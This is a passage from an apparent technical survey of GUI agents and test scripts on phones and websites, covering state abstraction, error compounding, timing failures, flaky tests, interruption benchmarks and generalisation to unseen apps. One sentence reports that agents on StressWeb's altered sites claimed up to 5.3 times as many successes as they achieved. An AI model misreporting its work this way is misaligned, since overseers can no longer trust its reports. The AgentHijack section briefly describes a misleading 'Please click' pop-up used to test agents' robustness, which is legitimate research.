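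When screens are merged, an arrow may work in only some of the merged states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Testing of Android Apps* (Romdhana, Merlo and colleagues, 2022) builds simplified models of apps to test exploration methods, and attaches a condition called a guard to such arrows. In its model of a social network, the login button leads to the main page only if the password is correct, and a chat opens only if there is at least one message. Permissions work the same way. A graph without guards contains routes that don't work in the app.

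Screens that require a particular sequence of actions, such as signing in, are also hard to reach by exploration. Romdhana and colleagues trained a neural network to explore each app, giving it 1,000 points for causing a crash or reaching a page that was new in that attempt, and deducting 100 for leaving the app and 1 for any other action. After an hour, the best version had executed an average of 42.6% of the code in 41 open-source apps, against 39.6% for random exploration. On a separate set of 68 apps, the tool reached 54.2%, against 43.9% for Monkey. It did best where it had to repeat a particular sequence to proceed, but in the tests on simplified apps the researchers had included the right username and password in its list of possible inputs. Without them, an explorer would have little chance of getting past a login page.

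Code coverage overstates how much of an app's state space a tool has explored. The same lines of code draw the alarm list for one alarm or fifty, so a tool could execute all the code and still have seen very few of the states.

An agent can also build the graph as it works, and then it needs only the part its task uses. *Agent-SAMA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that adds a node for each screen it reaches. The agent stores a short description of the screen, what should be true there, and what it expects to see next. If a new screen matches an earlier description, the agent reuses that node. If an action has an unexpected result, the agent looks for an earlier screen it had verified and plans a way back.

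Agent-SAMA completed 84% of the 25 tasks in the Mobile-Eval-E benchmark, up to 12% more than an earlier agent. It also chose between plans in a new way, so the graph may not account for the whole gain. On AndroidWorld it scored 63.7%, well below the best agents of 2026, so drawing a graph is not the only way to handle an app.

### What a learned policy does instead

Most agents have no graph. The model receives a screen it may never have seen and computes a probability for each action. If it computes the same probabilities for two different screens, it in effect treats them as one, which researchers call state abstraction. Training can produce a policy that chooses "tap Save" on thousands of the 737,280 forms without anyone listing them. A script's locator is also an abstraction, but a much cruder one, because it ignores everything except the property its author chose.

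An abstraction is sound if the differences it ignores don't matter. Bang and colleagues use a strict test, under which two states are equivalent if the same later actions always lead to the same outcomes. Choosing actions requires only that the same action be right in both states for the current task. The difference between light and dark themes can therefore be ignored for nearly every task. The number of unread messages can be ignored if the task is to set an alarm, but not if the task is to reply to each message. The differences a policy should ignore depend on the task, so they can't be fixed in advance.

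An agent may fail to respond to a difference that is visible on the screen. For example, it might type 6 for 6 p.m. into the time picker on a phone that uses the 24-hour format. Better training can correct this, since the screenshot shows the format.

If two states look the same, as in the pairs of file histories, training on single screens cannot teach an agent to tell them apart. The agent needs a memory or an extra action to find out which state it is in. Remembering the right events may still not be enough. Liu, Jin and colleagues gave models histories in which one file operation had succeeded and another had not, and then swapped the two files. The models often gave the same answer for both versions, and they made mistakes even when the agent's notes explicitly recorded what had happened to each file.

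A policy can also distinguish between screens it should treat the same. If the Save button is blue in every training example, the training objective does not favour relying on the word "Save" over relying on the colour. A model that relies on the colour will do well until a redesign makes the button green. Nobody writes down which differences a trained model ignores, so developers can only find out by testing it on varied screens.

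### How small errors add up

Even a policy with a good abstraction is sometimes wrong, and a task takes many steps. Mobile-Eval-E's tasks, for example, need 14.6 actions on average. As with a script that has to survive an update, if a task has *N* independent steps and the accuracy per step is *p*, the chance of getting them all right is p^N. Over 15 steps, an unfamiliar interface that lowers an agent's accuracy per step from 97% to 94% would lower its chance of completing the task from about 63% to about 40%.

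*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this formula only a baseline. The formula assumes that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at the next, and that one mistake always ruins the task, but neither assumption holds exactly for real agents.

Mistakes tend to cluster. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This may be partly because hard tasks cause more failures at every step. Successes also cluster, which makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks they carry out by sending commands to other programs, without a GUI. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks. If the steps were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the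 difference comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate result. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption, not an established law, and that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

The formula is even less accurate when the agent can repair its errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contains a repairable error, or has failed for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repairs, 63% of runs are clean after 15 steps, as before, and about 5% after 100. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, the figures are 86% and about 60%. These values are only illustrative, and the model leaves out the extra steps that repairs take.

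Real agents repair few of their more serious mistakes. Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs by six models on long computer tasks and found the step where each had gone wrong. They restored the computer to that point, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue. The models recognised that something was wrong in 20% to 38% of cases. The best two, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, went on to complete the task in 22% and 24% of cases. The study used only failed runs, which leaves out mistakes the agents had already repaired successfully, so the overall rate of repair must be higher. Newer models may also do better.

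Hidden state explains part of the difficulty. In these tests, an agent could see only its 20 most recent screenshots. Once it had taken more than 25 steps after a mistake, the screenshot of it was gone, but the wrong data was still in a file or database. None of the 180 attempts from this point succeeded. In tasks that involved several apps, the agents often corrected the app in front of them and never went back to the one where they had made the mistake.

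Clearing an agent's memory also does not undo some mistakes. Wang et al. describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restarting the agent would not have restored the account's name.

Bang and colleagues restarted an agent on tasks it had failed. It succeeded more often when returned to an earlier state in the same run than when it started from the beginning, especially when it had only one or two more attempts. Agents seldom went back like this by themselves. A separate recovery procedure, given the earlier screen as a target, raised the rate of successful returns more than tenfold.

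## Timing: delays, moving targets and interruptions

Some app states last only a moment. After a tap, the screen may be blank, then show a loading spinner, then part of a list. An action can fail because it arrives too early or after the screen has changed, even if it has the right target and comes at the right step in the workflow.

### Fixed delays

The simplest way for a script to cope with loading is to pause for a set time after each action. Record-and-replay tools typically save the pauses of the original session and repeat them. In *Towards Efficient Record and Replay*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this on nine common tasks in the messaging app WeChat. The recorder, SARA, finds elements by properties such as identifiers, so it did not depend on screen positions. Four of the nine replays still failed on the same phone because the internet connection was slower than during recording.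 On three other phones, 63% of replays failed, mainly because the older phones took longer to draw each screen.

Longer pauses fix this but slow the replay. With pauses of the recorded length, 11% of the tasks replayed successfully, in 23 seconds on average. Doubling the pauses raised the success rate to 33%, and multiplying them by five raised it to 77%. With pauses ten times as long, every task worked, but a replay took 218 seconds. WeChat's developers usually choose pauses of about that length, and they need more than ten minutes to set them by hand for a task of five events.

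The pauses have to be so long because, as with lost locators, one failure is enough to spoil a run. Suppose a script has 20 pauses and each is long enough 99% of the time. If the pauses are independent, the chance that all 20 are long enough is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so about 18% of runs fail. To cut failures to 1% of runs, each pause would have to be long enough 99.95% of the time, falling short only once in 2,000 attempts.

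Ikeura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WaitLens*, provide real figures for this calculation. The Chinese services company Meituan tests its mobile services with GUI agents, which pause for 20 seconds after every action. From recordings of 3,868 actions, the researchers worked out how often a shorter pause would have given the agent a screen that was not yet ready. The last two columns below extend their figures to a run of 20 actions, again assuming independence:

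| Fixed pause | Screens captured too early | Runs of 20 actions with at least one early screen | Total time spent pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 23.6% | more than 99% | 40 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 13.2% | 94% | 1 minute |
| 5 seconds | 8.0% | 81% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 2.3% | 37% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 0.13% | 3% | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

The true share of affected runs is probably lower, because a slow connection delays many steps of the same run and a screen captured too early does not always lead to a mistake. But a 20-second pause is not safe everywhere. In a separate sample from four cheap phones on slow connections, the screen was ready within 20 seconds for 463 of 468 clicks (98.9%), almost exactly the rate in the example that loses 18% of runs. In the same sample, 62.9% of the pausing time came after the screen was ready.

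### Waiting for a condition

A better script checks the screen several times a second and continues as soon as a condition holds, such as the hour field being visible. If the condition does not hold within a time limit, the script stops. The wait adjusts to the app's speed, but the script's author has to choose the right condition and a long enough limit.

*An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes several tests that sometimes failed because of timing. A test in JHipster, a tool for generating web applications, waited until a button was displayed and then clicked it. The click sometimes failed because the grey shade behind a pop-up window still covered the button. A test for the database InfluxDB created a label and then looked for it in the list of labels, which sometimes came back empty because the server had not finished saving the label.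 In a third project, Volley, the time limit was only 100 milliseconds, which was occasionally too short.

Condition waits therefore reduce timing failures but do not eliminate them. In *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing*, Pei, Sohn and colleagues (2023) collected 49 web tests that failed intermittently because of how they waited. The unreliable step was a fixed delay in 15 tests and a step that depended on a page element, such as waiting for it to appear, in the other 34. Developers repaired 31 of the 49 by adding or lengthening a wait time, including 16 of the 34 that depended on an element. The researchers suspect that developers often cannot easily tell which element a test should wait for. The sample probably misses most very rare failures, because it includes only tests whose result varied over 100 runs, and a test that fails once in a thousand runs has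 only about a 10% chance of failing in 100.

Another repair is to repeat the action. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (2026) describes a test for Firefox on the iPhone in which developers replaced an unreliable single tap with one that the test repeats up to a fixed number of times. Repeating a tap is harmless when it opens a menu, but before repeating one that sends a payment, a script would have to make sure that the earlier tap had no effect.

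A program can also detect from a screenshot whether a screen has finished loading. Feng and colleagues trained a small neural network on WeChat screens to do this, and all 23 of their test tasks replayed successfully with it. But this approach does not carry over well to other apps. Ikeura and colleagues tested AdaT, the earlier network that inspired Feng's, on Meituan screens without retraining it. AdaT classified all 848 test screens as fully loaded, although about half were not.

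WaitLens uses a small vision-language model trained on Meituan recordings. Every quarter of a second, the model checks a new screenshot against the screen before the action and up to four recent screenshots. The agent continues after two "ready" results in a row. The average wait fell from 20 seconds to 2.2, but 15.6% of screens were still captured too early, compared with 13.2% for a fixed 3-second pause. In some of the errors, the page looked complete but details such as a shop's opening status or a voucher's price updated after the model had classified it as ready. WaitLens receives neither the task nor the last action, so it cannot determine whether the price matters.

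### How much flakiness comes from waiting

Unlike fragility, flakiness appears when neither the test nor the app has changed, and problems with waiting are a leading cause. Romano and colleagues searched code changes and closed problem reports for words such as "flaky" and "intermittent", and examined 235 flaky GUI tests from 62 projects. Waiting problems caused 45.1% of them overall, 52.0% in web projects and 32.5% in Android projects, where the guidance for Espresso, the usual testing tool, is to switch off animations. Of the tests with waiting problems, 61 used an element before the app had finished drawing it, 26 failed because of animations and 19 because of data from the network. The other flaky tests failed because of differences between platforms, misuse of the testing tool or mistakes in the script's logic.

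*Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of other kinds of test, one of 201 fixes in open-source projects and one of 200 flaky tests at Mozilla. Waiting was also among the most common causes of flakiness in both.

However, these samples mostly contain tests whose flakiness somebody had explained. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, searched the records of more than 450,000 automated runs and found 86 end-to-end tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. End-to-end tests operate an application much as a user would. From the test code and run logs, they could identify a cause for only 42% of the 86 tests. The 45.1% is therefore best read as a share of explained flakiness, and the share among all flaky GUI tests could be higher or lower.

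### Four events in one step

An agent also has to wait for the app, and then it needs time to choose an action. In the Meituan sample of 468 clicks, calls to the model took 54.8% of the time between actions, and pausing took 42.3%. The screen may change while the model is running, so that the chosen action no longer fits. Benchmarks rarely penalise this. AndroidWorld's phone keeps running during calls to the model, but its scoring doesn't depend on when an action arrives.

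Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, divide a step into four events: the environment change (E), when something relevant to the task changes; the observation (O), when new information about the screen becomes available to the agent; decision commitment (D), when the agent can no longer alter its action; and action receipt (A), when the app receives the action.

Imagine an agent that is about to click "Continue" on a form when a banner appears above the button and pushes it down. Depending on the order of the events, this step or a similar one can go wrong in four ways:

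- **Missed:** the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it. An error message might appear and vanish between two screenshots.
- **Stale:** newer information is available before the agent commits, but the agent still acts on the old screenshot. The banner is already in the latest screenshot, and the click goes to the button's former position.
- **Invalidated:** the action is right at commitment and wrong at receipt. The banner appears just after the agent has sent the click.
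- **Late:** the action arrives after the opportunity has closed. The form might have expired while the model was thinking.

Each failure needs a different remedy. An agent that misses things has to keep observing the screen while it thinks. An agent that acts on stale information has to let new screenshots change a decision it is already making. If an action is no longer valid when it reaches the app, the agent has to deliver actions faster. If an action is late, the agent's whole response has to be faster.

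A single measurement of delay is not enough to tell why a click failed. Chen and Wang describe two runs in which an agent tried to click a notification 400 milliseconds after its last screenshot and failed. In the first run, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click. In the second, it vanished before the agent committed, but no screenshot had yet shown the change. Delivering the click faster would help in the first run, and taking screenshots more often would help in the second.

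### The ChronotopeGym experiments

To study these failures, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a test environment that runs each task under three conditions. In Paused, the task stops while the agent thinks. In Live, the task keeps running, as real software would. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots at the same times as in Live, but an action that was right for the first screenshot still counts. A drop between Paused and Replay would mean the changing screenshots confuse the agent. A drop between Replay and Live means the agent chose a suitable action, but the task changed before the action took effect.

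Each of the five tasks changes one thing. The agent has to click a notification before it disappears, click a moving balloon, type a four-digit code that may be replaced, click a button that a banner may push down, or follow a trading signal that may switch from "buy" to "sell". Each experiment used 100 trials, and agents had to pass a check in the Paused condition before taking part in a timing study.

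Chen and Wang report in their introduction, without naming the task, that one agent succeeded in 96% of trials in Replay and 29% in Live. The agent uses separate models to plan an action and to find its target on the screen. In their detailed results, Qwen3.8-27B, a medium-sized open model, clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial. It failed every time in Live because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted 4. On the balloon and trading tasks, its actions met the deadline but were wrong by the time they arrived, so its success rate also fell from 100% to 0%.

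Chen and Wang then compared three ways of handling a change that happens while the model is thinking. The agent can keep its action, run the model again on a newer screenshot, or update the action. An update uses the newer screenshot to replace only the click position or the typed code, without another call to the model. These are the successes of Qwen3.8-27B in 100 trials:

| What changes | Keep | Run the model again | Update |
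|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels after 2 seconds, then stays | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A new code replaces the old one after 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner moves the button after 2 seconds | 0 | not reported | 100 |

When the balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second or faster, updating the click raises success from 0% to 100%. The model call, the commitment and the receipt happen at the same times in both versions, so the gain comes entirely from fresher information. Running the model again works if the screen changes once and then stops changing. If the screen keeps changing, the second answer is also out of date, and the extra delay of up to 6.1 seconds can cause an otherwise successful action to fail.

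Updating has limits too. If the trading signal reverses, the agent needs a new decision, because updating the position or value of the old action won't help. Chen and Wang acknowledge that the updates are also specific to each task. A program that already knows to look for a balloon can find one in about a millisecond, but in an unfamiliar app any element might be the agent's target. For a labelled button, an ordinary locator could do the updating by looking up the button's current position in the element tree just before the tap.

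The experiments show that an agent can fail by acting on old information even when it chooses correctly and on time. They do not measure how often this happens in ordinary apps, because the researchers timed the changes to occur while the model was thinking. The alarm task is close to the Paused condition, since the time picker stays still until somebody touches it. Authenticator codes usually change every 30 seconds, so an agent that needs 5.3 seconds would encounter a change in about one attempt in six, and many services accept the previous code for a short while. Live video, games, maps with moving vehicles and pages that insert banners late are closer to the Live condition. The size of the problem also depends on the agent's speed. Chen and Wang's agent cut the median delay by 85.5% compared with an existing agent using the same model, mostly by generating less text and making fewer model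 calls. With 8 seconds to respond, it succeeded every time and the existing agent never did.

### Benchmarks with ordinary interruptions

Dialogs and warnings that interrupt a task are more common than moving buttons. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle them in 152 tasks across seven widely used Android apps, including shopping, maps and social media apps. It uses five kinds of interruption: battery or overheating warnings, network problems, crashes and freezes, permission dialogs, and requests such as update prompts or feedback forms.

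D-GARA interrupts the agent at a point where the dialog makes sense. For example, if a map app's screen contains at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine", a dialog asks for permission to use the phone's location. Accepting opens the phone's settings, and refusing closes the app. After each action, a program checks the element tree for signs that the agent has reached the goal, and people review the results.

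| Model | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% |

The average loss is 17.5 percentage points. The last two models were specially trained to operate GUIs, but interruptions still lowered their performance. D-GARA also reports a robust success rate, the share of the tasks an agent completed without interruptions that it also completed with them. Gemini's was 73.8%, but this measure mixes the effect of interruptions with ordinary variation between runs. Gemini completed 122 tasks without interruptions and 104 with them, but only 90 tasks were in both groups, so it completed 14 tasks with interruptions that it had failed without them. The drop from 122 to 104 is the better measure of the interruptions'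 effect.

Dialogs that an agent can dismiss cause little trouble. Adding a permission dialog did not stop Gemini or GPT-4o from completing any task they had completed without one. When a prompt offered both "Install Now" and "Close", agents typically chose "Close" and carried on. When "Close" was removed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's robust success rate fell from 96.2% to 41.3%, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B's from 82.4% to 9.3%. With only "Install Now" available, an agent has to go through the installation and find its way back to the task.

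Recovering from a crash can be harder than noticing it. In one case, GPT-4o had typed a book title into a shopping app's search box when the app crashed. It reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the title, although the box now contained a suggestion from the shop. GPT-4o relied on its history, which listed the title as entered, instead of the new screen.

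However, the agent could have seen the wrong text. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that D-GARA keeps the task state fully visible at each step. D-GARA doesn't test agents on events that appear and disappear between two screenshots, which Chen and Wang would class as missed.

Desktop agents face similar trouble. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary work on an Ubuntu computer, with each of nine "corruptions", making 3,321 tasks. Five corruptions change what the agent sees: pop-ups, a different screen resolution, marks on the screen, subtitles and overlapping windows. Two imitate outside actions (an accidental click and a minimised window). The last two are a lost network connection and a demand to log in.

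The best existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of the unaltered tasks and an average of 18.7% of the corrupted ones. Pop-ups reduced its success rate to 10.3%, the login demand to 10.5% and the changed resolution to 11.7%. Under each of the other six corruptions, it completed between 19% and 23% of tasks.

Several features of the benchmark make these numbers hard to apply to everyday use. All nine models failed at least three-quarters of the tasks even without corruption, so the results may not hold for more capable agents. One of the pop-ups displays the words "Please click" followed by a pair of coordinates, which is closer to a trick than to an ordinary notification. An agent without the password cannot pass a login page, so the sensible response is to stop and report the problem, but agents often kept trying.

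AgentHijack's most useful finding is that agents can mishandle changes they did not cause. After an accidental click opened a menu, UI-TARS focused on the menu and abandoned its task of creating a file. When another program minimised the window, UI-TARS attributed the change to its own last action. Sun and colleagues added a second model, which describes each change on the screen and checks the starting conditions, and trained the agent further on corrupted tasks. Average success under corruption rose from 18.7% to 22.9%. Success with pop-ups doubled to 21.5%, but success with a changed resolution rose by less than a percentage point. Because the researchers took the training tasks from the same benchmark, part of the gain may come from familiarity with it.

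On websites, a click may also do nothing. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten working websites, such as a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. They ran each task under normal conditions and in six altered versions, and measured the share of intermediate checkpoints that an agent passed. In one version, each action had a 35% chance of failing, and in another, pop-ups interrupted the task.

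Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged about 54% on the normal sites, 46% with failing actions and 43% with pop-ups. People passed every checkpoint in every version. They needed 7.0 actions on the normal sites and 10.3 with failing actions, close to the 10.8 expected if they simply repeated whatever had failed (7 ÷ 0.65). A seven-action script that never retries would get through a site with failing actions in only about 5% of runs (0.65^7). The agents' average fell by about 8 points on these sites, so they evidently retry a great deal too.

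Retrying is the right response in StressWeb because a failed action never takes effect later. Real sites are often slow, so the first click on "Place order" may not have taken effect yet when the agent clicks again, and the customer then gets two orders. StressWeb's results may therefore overstate how well an agent that retries without checking would do on real sites.

Agents did much worse when Bai and colleagues made some buttons require a double click without saying so on the page. The agents' average score fell to 26%, and one agent repeated the same action 92 times in a row. In the altered versions, agents also reported up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

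### The same dialog in front of a script and an agent

Suppose a shopping app shows an update prompt with the buttons "Install now" and "Close" while a program is searching for a product. A script that taps a fixed point will tap whatever is there now, which could be "Install now". A script that locates the search button by its label may still find it in the element tree behind the prompt, as the JHipster test did, but the click will fail or have no effect. Waiting longer won't help, because the prompt stays until someone responds to it.

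The script's author can add a branch that closes the prompt. But the prompt may appear at any step or not at all, so the script has to check for it before every step. A battery warning with different wording needs another branch.

An agent doesn't need a branch for the prompt, and it can often handle a prompt it has never seen before. It sees the prompt in its next screenshot, works out that it is unrelated to the search, and chooses "Close". It is less reliable if the prompt leads somewhere else before the task can continue, as the one-button test in D-GARA showed.

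An agent's other weakness is the time it takes to choose an action. A script that looks up the search button and clicks it leaves only a fraction of a second for a prompt to get in the way, while an agent leaves several seconds. If a prompt appears at a random moment during a step like those in the Meituan recordings, it has about a 55% chance of appearing while the model is working. The agent then taps a point it chose before the prompt appeared, without checking whether the screen has changed, as a script with fixed coordinates would. Unlike the script, it gets another screenshot afterwards and can correct the mistake if it recognises that the prompt, not its own plan, led to the new screen.

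Developers can shorten the time in which the screen can change unnoticed by having the agent's program capture the screen again just before each tap and compare it with the screenshot the model used. If a dialog has appeared, the program cancels the tap and calls the model again. The comparison has to ignore changes that don't matter to the task. On a page with a playing video, a program that reacted to every difference would keep calling the model and never tap.

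## What counts as unseen, and the first measurements

Agents can often handle an unseen dialog, but researchers also call tasks, whole apps and operating systems "unseen". The word only means that something was absent from a particular set of training data, so a score on unseen tasks is hard to interpret without knowing what was absent and from which data.

### Six kinds of novelty

Suppose developers have trained an agent to set alarms in Google's Clock app and to do various tasks in other apps. They could then test it on six kinds of novelty:

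| Kind of novelty | What the training covered | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | The app and the template | An alarm for 7:45 PM, after training on other times |
| New template | The app | Starting a timer, after training only on alarms |
| New version of a known app | An earlier version | The 2025 redesign of the Clock app |
| New app in a known category | Other apps of the same kind | Another phone maker's clock |
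| New category | Only apps of other kinds | A banking app |
| New operating-system version | The same app on an older system | The Clock app after an Android upgrade that changes the permission dialogs |

Some of these kinds contain others, since an app in a new category is also a new app. But the kinds don't form a scale from easy to hard, because a test's difficulty depends on how far its screens and steps differ from those the agent has learned, and the labels don't measure that.

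A redesigned app can differ more from the version an agent was trained on than an app the agent has never seen. In the GitLab example, the link "48 Commits" became a button labelled "History". An agent trained on the old version might do better on a competing site that still has a link labelled "Commits". Likewise, another maker's clock app with a round plus button at the bottom centre would look more like Google's old Clock app than Google's new one does.

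A new instance of a familiar task can also be hard. An agent that has learned to add calendar events for next week may fail if the date is three years away, because it has to find out how to change the year. By contrast, an app for recording when houseplants were watered may belong to a new category but consist of a list, a plus button and a short form, all of which the agent has used in other apps.

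The kinds of unseen interface also overlap. An Android upgrade often comes with new versions of Google's apps, so a test on a new system may also be a test on redesigned apps.

### The contextual decision process

Researchers make "unseen" precise by adding one variable to the model of states, observations and actions described earlier. This variable, the context *c*, stands for everything that stays the same during one attempt at a task, such as the app, its version and the goal. The full name of the model is the contextual Markov decision process. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced it with the roles reversed. Their learner was a website deciding what to show, and the context was the customer, whose age or location the website might not know. (*Contextual Decision Process* is also the name of a different model, in *Contextual Decision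 Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), where the "context" changes at every step.)

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, apply the model to phone apps. In the notation used earlier, an attempt runs as follows:

1. The test program draws a context *c* and keeps it fixed until the attempt ends.
2. At each step, the agent receives o_t = Ω(s_t, c) and chooses an action a_t, and the software moves to s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t, c).
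3. At the end, a checker returns a reward *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The developers divide the contexts into two sets that share no member, C_train and C_test, and the agent practises only in C_train. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward in the other set:

J(π) = E[r | π, c], averaged over the contexts c in C_test

J is the agent's success rate in contexts where it has never practised. Zero-shot transfer is its performance there without further training. A new template may change only the goal and the check, while a redesign changes how the screen looks (Ω), what the actions do (T), or both.

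The definition rules out further training on the test contexts, but the agent can still learn about an app during the attempt. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the policy may use the whole history of the attempt, so an agent can open a few menus to find out what kind of app it is in. If it keeps notes for its next attempt in the same app, the test is no longer zero-shot.

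The survey also defines the generalisation gap, which is performance in training contexts minus performance in test contexts. An agent can have a small gap and still perform poorly, and one that always fails has a gap of zero. Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of its training contexts and 60% of its test contexts, while another succeeds in 40% and 38%. The second agent's gap is only 2 points, but the first is far better in unfamiliar apps. The gap also shrinks if the test contexts happen to be easier, so the survey recommends looking at test performance first.

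Separate training and test sets do not guarantee much novelty either. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they can cover the same range. An agent trained on small and large fonts and tested on medium ones only has to interpolate. Gu and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution. If so, success on a random sample of popular apps predicts success on other popular apps, but perhaps not on a company's in-house software.

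### Early tests on new websites, apps and Android versions

Two datasets from 2023 were among the first to include separate test sets for several kinds of novelty. Both consist of human demonstrations, and an agent's score was how often it predicted the person's next action.

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to propose and carry out 2,350 tasks on 137 websites popular in the United States. The training set has 1,009 tasks from travel, shopping and entertainment sites. The three test sets have 252 new tasks on the training websites, 177 tasks on new websites in the same three domains, and 912 tasks on websites in two new domains, "information" and "service".

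The agent first used a small language model to pick 50 promising elements from each page, which had more than 1,000 on average. A larger model then chose an element and an operation, such as a click. A step counted as correct only if both matched the demonstration. The best version got 52.0% of steps right on familiar websites, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% in new domains.

New domains were therefore no harder than new websites. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from how each website is designed and responds, because tasks in different domains share many operations. This evidence is only suggestive, since there were just two held-out domains, both made up of well-known English-language sites.

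The test sets might also differ in difficulty for reasons other than familiarity. GPT-3.5 is a rough check because the researchers gave it three worked examples instead of training it on the familiar sites. It got 17.4%, 16.2% and 18.6% of steps right on the three sets, so they seem about equally hard without that training. The trained model's 13-point loss is therefore probably due to the unfamiliar websites. GPT-4's score did fall, from 36.2% to 30.1% and 26.4%, but it was tested on only 50 tasks per set.

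Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) collected far more demonstrations for *Android in the Wild*, 715,142 of them, on four versions of Android and eight phone models. They split the data in five ways. The standard split is random. The version split tests agents on Android 13 after training on versions 10 to 12, and the domain split tests them on apps and websites absent from training.

The other two tests concern the wording of the instruction. For the subject test, a language model replaced the things mentioned with blanks, giving templates such as "add {subject1} to the cart on {subject2}". All instructions with the same template went to the same side of the split. The verb test did the same with verbs, so "open the shopping cart" and "view the shopping cart" went to the same side.

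The table shows the average share of a task's actions that matched the demonstration. The researchers trained one agent from scratch on the demonstrations. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model given five examples in its instructions.

| Test | Trained agent | PaLM 2 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.1% | 39.6% |
| New verb template | 70.4% | 41.7% |
| New subject template | 68.5% | 44.4% |
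| New Android version | 63.2% | 29.5% |
| New app or website | 59.7% | 35.8% |

The trained agent's score fell 3 to 5 points with new wording, 10 points on a new Android version, and 13 points on a new app or website. PaLM 2 did worst on the new Android version, but it attempted only 288 tasks per test, and the margins of error for the two hardest tests overlap.

The standard test requires little generalisation. In the part of the dataset that covers Google's apps, 625,542 demonstrations share 306 instructions, about 2,000 each, so a random split puts nearly every instruction in both the training and test sets. The domain test is not strictly comparable with the others because it leaves out Google's apps and the single-step tasks. The researchers say that the version test also reflects changes to Google's apps between Android versions, so it mixes two kinds of novelty. Neither dataset has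 a separate test for familiar apps that have been redesigned.

### More demonstrations, and a wider gap

If agents do worse in new apps, developers might collect more demonstrations. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies how many they would need. It introduces AndroidControl, a set of 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps, recorded by twenty people over a year. Each demonstration includes the overall goal and an instruction for every step, such as "set the hours to 6".

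AndroidControl has four test sets: one similar to the training data, and one each for unseen apps, unseen tasks and unseen categories of app. Li and colleagues trained copies of a language model, PaLM 2S, on between 5 and 13,604 demonstrations. These are its shares of correct steps when it received only the overall goal:

| Training demonstrations | Similar to training | Unseen apps | Gap in points |
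|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 11.9 |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 12.3 |

More data helped in both cases, but much more in familiar apps. The gap may have widened partly because the researchers let training adjust more parameters from 1,000 demonstrations upwards. When they kept the number of adjustable parameters small throughout, the gap still grew, to 8.7 points at 10,000 demonstrations.

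Given an instruction for each step, the model trained on all the data got 83.2% of steps right on the similar test set and 78.5% in unseen apps. It lost about 5 points, compared with 12 when it had only the goal, which suggests that finding a named control carries over to new apps better than working out what to do next. The loss from moving to new apps may be larger than 5 points, because the unseen apps seem to be somewhat easier. Their screens contain fewer elements, and after only 100 demonstrations the model did better in them (62.7%) than on the similar test set (58.6%).

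Li and colleagues then estimated how much data a reliable agent would need. An agent must get about 99% of steps right to complete 95% of five-step tasks without a mistake (0.99^5 ≈ 0.95). The share of correct steps had risen roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Extending this line gave estimates of 2 million demonstrations for tasks like those in training and 150 million for tasks outside it. Recording 150 million would take almost 10,000 years at the pace of the original collection.

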